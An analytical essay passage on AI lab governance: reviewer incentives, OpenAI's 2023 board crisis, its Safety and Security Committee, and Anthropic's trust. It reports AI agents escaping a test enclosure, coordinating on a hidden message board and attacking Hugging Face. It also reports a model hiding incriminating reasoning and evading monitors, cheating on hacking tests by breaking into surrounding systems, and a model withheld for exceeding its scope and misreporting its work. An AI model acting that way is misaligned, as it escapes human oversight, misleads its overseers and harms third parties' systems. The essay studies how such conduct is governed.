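*The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014) reports a similar pattern among stock analysts. In the year before joining a company they covered, analysts shifted their forecasts, target prices and recommendations in its favour, compared with those of other analysts.

*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) found more encouraging results. It linked credit analysts' careers to their ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans that banks sell to investors) and found that investment banks more often hired the accurate analysts. Kempf also used two separate sources of variation in an analyst's chance of getting a bank job, and both indicated that accuracy improved as that chance rose. The prospect of a better job apparently made analysts work harder to get ratings right, much as in Holmström's model.

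The findings are compatible, because an analyst can be more accurate in general and still favour one firm. Kempf herself found some evidence of this. According to ProMarket, analysts who left Moody's were normally no worse at rating their future employers, but they began to rate those employers' securities less well in their last year.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on financial markets, often move to private firms that defend companies against it. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They asked whether lawyers bound for private practice went easy on companies or were tough to show off their skill. The evidence mostly suggested that they were tougher, with some signs of leniency among lawyers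 based in Washington.

A future employer may reward skill, favours or both, but only if it can see them. A bank can check an analyst's old ratings against later defaults, and a law firm can look up how an SEC lawyer's cases ended. Another lab can't easily check whether a safety reviewer was right about a confidential model that never caused a disaster. The incentive to be accurate is therefore probably weaker for AI safety reviewers than it was for Kempf's analysts, while the incentive to please a future employer could be just as strong. Staff reviewers are in a more awkward position than the analysts because they already work for the company whose product they judge.

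The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst takes a job with an entity they helped rate, as Kempf notes. This makes it possible to review the ratings the analyst gave shortly before leaving.

### Does it help to be unpaid, or an outsider?

An unpaid member with no shares has no pay or equity to lose, and the lab can't promote her. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity for roughly this reason, and the reviewers of DeepMind's hospital work were unpaid. Serving on these terms removes two of the four pressures, but concerns about the next job and access remain.

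People move between labs and the groups that assess them. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Greenblatt has since moved from Redwood to METR. An outside assessor may reasonably wonder whether the lab she is assessing will one day employ her. She might then go easy on it or do unusually careful work, and the studies of analysts give some reason to expect either.

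Outside assessors also depend on the lab to invite them back. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors, so the dismissals evidently didn't end its work with METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These terms protect critical findings fairly well, but they don't oblige OpenAI to invite the same assessor again, and a group that has built a team around this work would presumably like a second contract.

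Independence also leaves members with less time for the work. Suppose an unpaid member of an advisory panel can spare one day a month and needs ten days to understand the evidence on a new model. She can follow one release a year properly, while a staff reviewer with 220 working days could follow 22. If the company releases six models, she has to rely on someone else's judgment for five of them. She also misses the conversations in which engineers mention that a test didn't work. Following all six releases would take sixty days a year, and few people can give a lab that much time unpaid. Those who can are likely to be retired or rich, or to have an employer that pays for their time and has its own interest in the lab.

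## Why did OpenAI's board fail to make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

The independent directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board held no equity in the company and, unlike outside advisers, could vote to dismiss its chief executive. They voted to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. By 21 November, the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board.

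Most of the detail comes from sworn evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Many of the witnesses were defending their own conduct. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI in May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman.

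### The board's legal position

The nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did, including the business that Microsoft and other investors had funded. Its board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independent directors formed a majority, and on 16 November they signed a document that ended Altman's employment and replaced him with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

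Nobody has seriously disputed that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". But over the next few days, their formal authority gave them little actual control over who ran the company.

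The board's main stated reason for dismissing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). The board's statement contained no examples.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced the dismissal and removed Brockman as its chairman. The board expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he quit. Windows Central reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he heard the news only after the decision, when someone pulled him out of a meeting. Altman went home and set up what he later described to The New Yorker as a "sort of government-in-exile" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*).

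Investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were the first outsiders to press for Altman's return. He went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday while talks continued. That night the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

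In a letter on Monday, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Published figures differ because the number of signatures rose through the day. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gives an early figure, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives 738 by 5:10 p.m. New York time. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to people with direct knowledge quoted by the Financial Times in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Later accounts say "more than 750". The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody seems to have shown that the total was badly wrong.

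Investors were also considering legal action by then, customers were asking Anthropic and Cohere about switching, and the head of Salesforce was offering to match OpenAI researchers' pay. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever apologised and signed the employees' letter. The other three directors still outnumbered him on the board, now down to four members. On Monday night they were reportedly prepared to find out whether employees would really quit, but they gave in on Tuesday.

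Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not immediately regain their board seats. Microsoft received a non-voting seat. Nadella testified that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He described their input as suggestions.

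### Why almost everyone signed

Employees had money at stake. Press reports that autumn described a plan to let them sell shares to investors led by Thrive, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A company that had lost its chief executive and most of its researchers was unlikely to fetch that price. Thrive therefore had a reason to want Altman back, and employees who expected to sell had a strong one.

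It's hard to say how much the sale mattered. Sutskever said under oath that he hadn't worried about losing his equity that weekend. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her signature is therefore little evidence of whether Altman had been honest with the board. Other signatories may have liked Altman, or been angry at how the directors dismissed him.

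Microsoft's offer meant that employees had much less to lose than usual by resigning. An employee who followed Altman there could expect to keep her salary and most of her colleagues, and Microsoft already supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. Signing the letter was also safer than it looks, because once 747 employees had signed, the 23 who hadn't stood out more than those who had.

The employees never had to carry out their threat to leave. Altman later told staff, in a message OpenAI published, that the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer. Some signatories were presumably bluffing, but if even one in four had left, OpenAI would have lost about 187 people in a week, and the directors had no way of knowing which ones.

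### The case against the board

Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, has made some of the harshest criticisms of the board. In October 2025 testimony, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. At the trial he added that the board had taken legal advice that "wasn't very good".

Sutskever's 52-page memo, written at the independent directors' request, also had weaknesses. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She had also given Sutskever an account of why Altman left his previous job, which he hadn't checked with the colleague who told her. One passage accused Altman of misrepresenting the company lawyer's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body with Microsoft. Sutskever hadn't asked the lawyer,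 and he conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Hardly anyone outside the boardroom could say what Altman was supposed to have done. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got "a specific answer" and called the attempt to remove Altman "amateur city", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion, so Nadella wasn't a neutral judge, but a major partner is easy for the other side to recruit when the board hasn't explained its decision.

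The directors also handled the staff badly. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she has since said that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer. Her answer is defensible as a point about the nonprofit's duties, since a charity meant to make AI benefit humanity might in some circumstances do better without its company. But it was a disastrous thing to tell employees, who quoted it against the board in their letter.

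The secrecy was defensible. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman had known of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Warning Microsoft or a wider group of executives would have risked alerting him. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", so it is understandable that they didn't put their concerns to him first.

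But the need for surprise ended on Friday afternoon, and the directors still had a whole weekend to explain themselves. They may have feared a lawsuit, or exposing the executives who had confided in them. Their case also rested so heavily on secondhand evidence that publishing it would have been awkward. Toner's fuller account came too late to affect the outcome. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes her as saying in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and she gave sworn evidence on this in 2026.

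Altman, also under oath, answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to look into the events. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report.

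WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner had said much the same about trust in December. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without fully investigating, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they hadn't foreseen that dismissing him would destabilise the company.

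That last finding is weaker than it may sound, because a board can have good reason to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had little reason to want a finding that bringing him back was a mistake. The finding that the old board had acted within its powers is more persuasive, since it did nothing to help the new board. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

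### What a different charter could have supplied

The directors lacked information well before November. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. A charter could have fixed much of this by requiring notice of every major release and giving the board its own lawyer and analyst, as well as the right to question employees without going through Altman. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. A similar hotline could have let the earlier board hear complaints directly from more people than Murati and Sutskever.

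Better rules could also have helped the board justify its decision. For example, the charter could have let the board suspend a chief executive on full pay for 30 days while an outside investigator took evidence, heard his side and wrote a summary for staff. The directors could then have explained this process to Nadella on Friday night. Altman could still have rallied his supporters from home, but asking 770 people to wait for a report is easier than asking them to trust the board. One objection is that competitors could have used the 30 days to recruit OpenAI's researchers.

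Arranging a successor is harder. Murati looked like an excellent choice because she already ran research, product and safety, and her complaints had helped persuade the board. But Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve, and that within three days she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

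Murati said her criticisms of Altman were "completely management related", and in 2022 she had given him a list of them directly, which suggests that she wanted him to manage better. But the directors seem to have taken her evidence against him as a sign that she would help replace him. A charter can require a succession plan, and before dismissing a CEO, a board can ask its candidate for the job whether she would defend the decision in front of the whole company.

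The directors lacked the staff's loyalty, which no charter could have given them. Toner and McCauley came to the office for some board meetings, and even Sutskever, a fellow director, had little contact with either of them. Altman had hired many of the employees and run the company they hoped would make them rich. California law largely prevents employers from blocking staff moves to a competitor, so the board couldn't simply have forbidden the move to Microsoft. OpenAI might have negotiated a promise from Microsoft not to hire its staff in bulk during a dispute, though competition law limits such promises and Microsoft would have had little reason to agree. To gain allies among the employees, the directors would have had to spend time with them over several years.

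### Dismissing an executive and stopping a release

The case is weaker evidence than it seems that a safety body at a lab can never win against management, because the directors attempted the most disruptive thing a board can do. Holding back one model would threaten employees far less. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an employee expects to sell $1 million of shares. If she thinks that dismissing the chief executive has a 50% chance of making them worthless, her expected loss is $500,000. If a month's delay to one model would lower the share price by 2%, she loses $20,000. She might object to the delay, but she probably wouldn't threaten to move to Microsoft over it.

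Delaying a launch is also easier to explain than firing a chief executive, and it doesn't require finding a replacement. To justify a delay, the directors could have pointed to a test result and said what had to change before launch. But the reason they gave for dismissing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid", referred to years of small incidents that meant little to anyone who hadn't been there.

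In other ways, stopping a release is harder than dismissing a chief executive. The board has to know about the release in time, and OpenAI's board didn't when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. The board also has to win the argument again for the next model, against an executive who still has his job and controls what the directors hear.

If Altman ignored an order to halt a release, the directors could go to court or dismiss him, though the board's 2023 dismissal of him did not last. They would start from a stronger position than Toner and her colleagues did, because employees, investors and Microsoft could all immediately understand that he had released something the board told him not to release.

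## Has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee been able to stop a release?

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which now reviews models before release. Its chair has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which models were involved, and there is no public case of the committee blocking a model that management was determined to release.

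### From advice to a right to halt

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with power only to advise the full board, where Altman also had a vote. He sat on the committee with three other directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five senior employees, including Aleksander Mądry and John Schulman. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) wrote that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny.

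After Altman and the employees left the committee in September 2024, the committee, now led by Zico Kolter, could delay a release "along with the full board", according to OpenAI. This didn't make clear whether the committee's four members could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed. The answer may be in a resolution the board passed on 15 September, the day before the announcement, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

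A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, lets the committee demand extra safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model's risk falls within the limits that would normally allow it to go out. So management can't overcome an objection just by showing that the model passed the tests in the company's own safety framework. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that Delaware set almost the same terms.

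| Date | Members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five employees | Recommends to the full board |
| September 2024 | Four directors, without Altman | Can delay a release "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | The same four | Can require a halt, and has an "effective approval right" by contract |

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The more important change was probably that OpenAI now has to answer to someone outside the company if it weakens those powers. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Either side can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

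The attorney general has no veto over such a change, though, and the memorandum sets no penalty for ignoring the committee. If the company released a model over the committee's objection, the nonprofit could remove the company's directors, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on their own removal. The only other remedy would be to go to court.

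### Considering only the mission

On safety and security, OpenAI's board and the members of its Safety and Security Committee must "consider only the Mission" and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation like OpenAI can usually weigh shareholders' interests as well.

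Counting the company's earnings could change how a director votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model now would bring benefits worth 10 and expected harm worth 15 to the public, and would earn the company 20. A director who counts everything gets 10 + 20 − 15 = 15 and votes to release, while one who counts only the mission gets 10 − 15 = −5 and votes to wait.

But managers could argue that some of the revenue serves the mission, since it pays for safety research and keeps a careful company at the frontier. If they persuade the director to count 6 of the 20, her total rises to 10 + 6 − 15 = 1, and she votes to release. The argument may be honest, but it brings revenue back into a decision that was supposed to exclude it. A court would find it hard to determine what a director had actually been thinking.

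The coalition Not For Private Gain called this duty the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission.

OpenAI had to send the attorney general the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but it hasn't made the contract public or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring, but the public description of that practice, from September 2024, was ambiguous. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which the company expects in 2027 or sooner.

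### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for more data before its final review "many other times", which also delayed the model, and that the company hadn't pushed back when the committee used its authority.

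Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that an internal safety body at a major lab can affect release dates. He had some reason to describe the committee as active, since OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. But he was under oath, and internal records could have contradicted him.

How much this proves depends on details that Kolter didn't give. A two-month delay to OpenAI's main product would have been a far more serious test than a two-day delay to a minor model. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for things management didn't mind giving. Kolter also spoke of having "requested" delays that the committee has the power to require, though this may just be courtesy between colleagues.

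The informal delays are encouraging. In Aghion and Tirole's model, even a poorly informed superior has leverage. A committee uses that leverage when it won't finish its review until it sees more data, provided its members know which data to ask for.

### Astra and its successor

GPT-6 Astra was the committee's hardest known case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

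OpenAI had a reasonable case for the release. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The US government had also reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme, as Altman confirmed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

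However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI said that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a fair point, but good test results are a little less reassuring when it's harder to see why the model behaved well.

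A committee with a duty only to the mission should be well placed to judge this trade-off. We don't know whether the SSC did so, because OpenAI didn't mention it in either announcement. If the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee presumably approved Astra or at least chose not to object. There is also no public sign that it caused the August delay, which OpenAI attributed to its framework and to lessons from the Hugging Face break-in.

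Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain didn't mention the committee in the statement ITPro quoted, and nothing else public connects the committee to the decision.

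The committee may still have had some influence, because managers who expect it to refuse a release may withdraw the model first. Outsiders would then see exactly what they saw in September. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to hold the model back. It had just admitted that its agents had broken into outside websites, and another incident involving a model already known to exceed its instructions would have been very damaging. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model, but without the committee's records, outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about the SSC.

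OpenAI also didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. It had learned in July that a model withheld from the public can still be unsafe inside the company.

### The decision to keep testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability on systems it believed it had sealed off from the internet. Its staff had several chances to stop the test. Not For Private Gain assembled most of these dates from OpenAI's own reports and from press coverage.

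| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board | A team noticed as early as May but didn't grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Staff responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | It repaired the server, which also wiped the message board |
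| 7 July | The repair was complete | It resumed cyber testing |
| The following weekend | Agents attacked Hugging Face | It didn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It later found that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | It said the SSC would oversee the investigation |

So employees made the decision on 27 June. It isn't publicly known who authorised the restart on 7 July, or whether anyone told the committee about the suspicious activity or the crashed server. The committee's first known involvement came after the attack.

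The committee's formal remit covers more than releases. The memorandum refers to overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a right to require "mitigation measures" could easily include stopping a test. But OpenAI says the committee gets regular technical reports and briefings on major releases. Those briefings wouldn't cover a test of an unreleased model, and a regular report might arrive weeks after the responders have made their decision.

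The duty to consider only the mission doesn't clearly help either, because it binds directors and committee members, and the people who let the test continue were employees. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general secured their commitments for exactly this kind of decision. That may be true, but no one in the published timeline seems to have been a director.

A release review also examines the public version of a model, which has safeguards that the agents in the attack were working without. OpenAI says those safeguards would have prevented the attack. A committee could have reviewed the public version of Sol carefully and been right to approve it, but learned little about how the model behaves in a test without the safeguards.

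To intervene, Kolter's committee would have needed to hear about the trouble in June, from someone who thought it was serious. A standing rule might have worked better, because part-time directors can't otherwise supervise decisions that staff make in an afternoon. The rule could, for example, stop a test automatically when agents escape their enclosure and let only the committee restart it.

### A rich nonprofit with a small committee

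The OpenAI Foundation could afford to hire analysts for the committee. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Most of that is shares, which would have to be sold before they could fund salaries. But in March 2026 the foundation also announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten analysts, at an assumed cost of $1 million each, would take 1% of that $1 billion.

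The foundation made its first full-time hires that same month, mainly for grantmaking and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive.

Under the memorandum, the company must staff the committee properly once the nonprofit reasonably asks for help. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee's apparent lack of staff may therefore come from directors who haven't asked. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that campaigners published a year after the restructuring, wrongly claims that the memorandum makes the foundation responsible for staffing the committee.

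The directors who could ask also help run the company. In early September 2026, the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, an SSC member, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from the Musk trial showed he also held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's products.

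A customer such as a bank that puts a model in front of its clients has good reason to want a safe one, even if it comes out later, and the bank's chief executive probably knows a lot about managing risk. But a director whose business depends on OpenAI would find it awkward to start a public fight with OpenAI's management. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its directors are independent, and has the company's compliance chief help train directors in their duties to both boards.

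Delaware's agreement required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, to stay off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The agreements gave the foundation a year to find the second of these directors. It did so about six weeks before the deadline, when it appointed Paul Christiano. That left nine of its 11 directors on both boards.

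### Paul Christiano joins

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains a government adviser, but the foundation said he would recuse himself from model evaluations and all other government work that concerns OpenAI.

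Christiano (2026) gave unusually blunt reasons for a new director in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while current training methods could produce systems that seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He warned against treating these figures as precise, but they imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow.

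He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he wanted to offer the committee expertise. He also mentioned slowing development where necessary.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he should make the committee more likely to know the facts for itself, because he can read a technical report and notice what is missing, which few company directors can do. But he can only do this if he sees the report, and he is one part-time member with other work.

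Christiano's reputation is useful to OpenAI too, and *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the company appointed him partly for publicity amid the uproar over its safety record. He seems to have anticipated this, writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices and that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His statement makes it harder for OpenAI to use his name as proof that a model is safe. He might have had more leverage over the next release if he had also said what would make him resign.

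By his own standard, the committee is hard to judge at all, since almost nothing it does is verifiable from outside.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI's company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it. No court has yet tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation by handing over little beyond public material and redacted messages.

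California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

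California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It didn't present the suit as a claim for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention that agreement, although the same attorney general negotiated it. A nuisance may have been easier to prove, because the state can point to what the agents did to other people's computers. To prove a breach of the mission-only duty, it would have to show what directors considered, and they may not have known about the test.

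The state also quoted a warning about irreversible loss of control, which it attributed to current and former OpenAI employees but which matches a sentence in Christiano's statement. His candid warning is therefore part of a case against the foundation he now helps to direct, and OpenAI's lawyers may prefer that its next safety director write less as a result.

If the SSC's minutes and briefings from June and July come out in court, they would probably show whether the committee had heard about the escaping agents before the attack.

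The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish an account of its progress towards the mission "at least annually", and the public might have learned some of this sooner from that report. The first anniversary of the agreement fell in late October 2026, but no report appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee has delayed a model, what the committee was told about the Hugging Face test and how many people work for it.

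## Does the power to appoint directors give Anthropic's trust a lasting hold?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has no known right to halt a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require a halt. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, under terms that protect the trust well against outside investors but less well against the company's founders.

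### One share and seven seats

The trust holds one Class T share. According to NDTV Profit, this share carries no economic rights and generally no vote on other shareholder matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. The trust held 1,000 such shares until September 2026, when Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation (its founding document, filed with the state of Delaware) to merge them into one, which did not change the trust's power.

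loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, set out who filled the board's seats shortly before the listing in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

| Seats | Who elected them | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

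Jay Kreps, a director appointed by the trust, resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest. His departure left the trust with three of the six remaining directors. Under the October certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors opposed the other three over a release, Amodei would decide. It is unclear whether the trust filled the seat before the shares began trading, or whether the tie-break survived the amendments made for the listing.

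The trust's members serve one-year terms and choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic puts it. Consultation lets management argue against a candidate but apparently not reject one. The trustees' pay does not appear to be public.

In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who had just joined. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move shows that a ban on owning shares doesn't stop a trustee from later taking a job at the company,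 though nothing suggests that he was lenient toward Anthropic as a trustee.

None of the four made a career in AI safety. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke presumably knows a lot about resisting pressure from powerful people, which may be mostly what the job requires. But he would have to rely on someone else to judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good.

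### Three years to a majority, and a few weeks with one

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 and planned to phase in its seats so that the trust could elect a majority of the board by 2027. Kreps joined the board in 2024, and Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Critics complained that the trust was slow to fill the seats it already had a right to.

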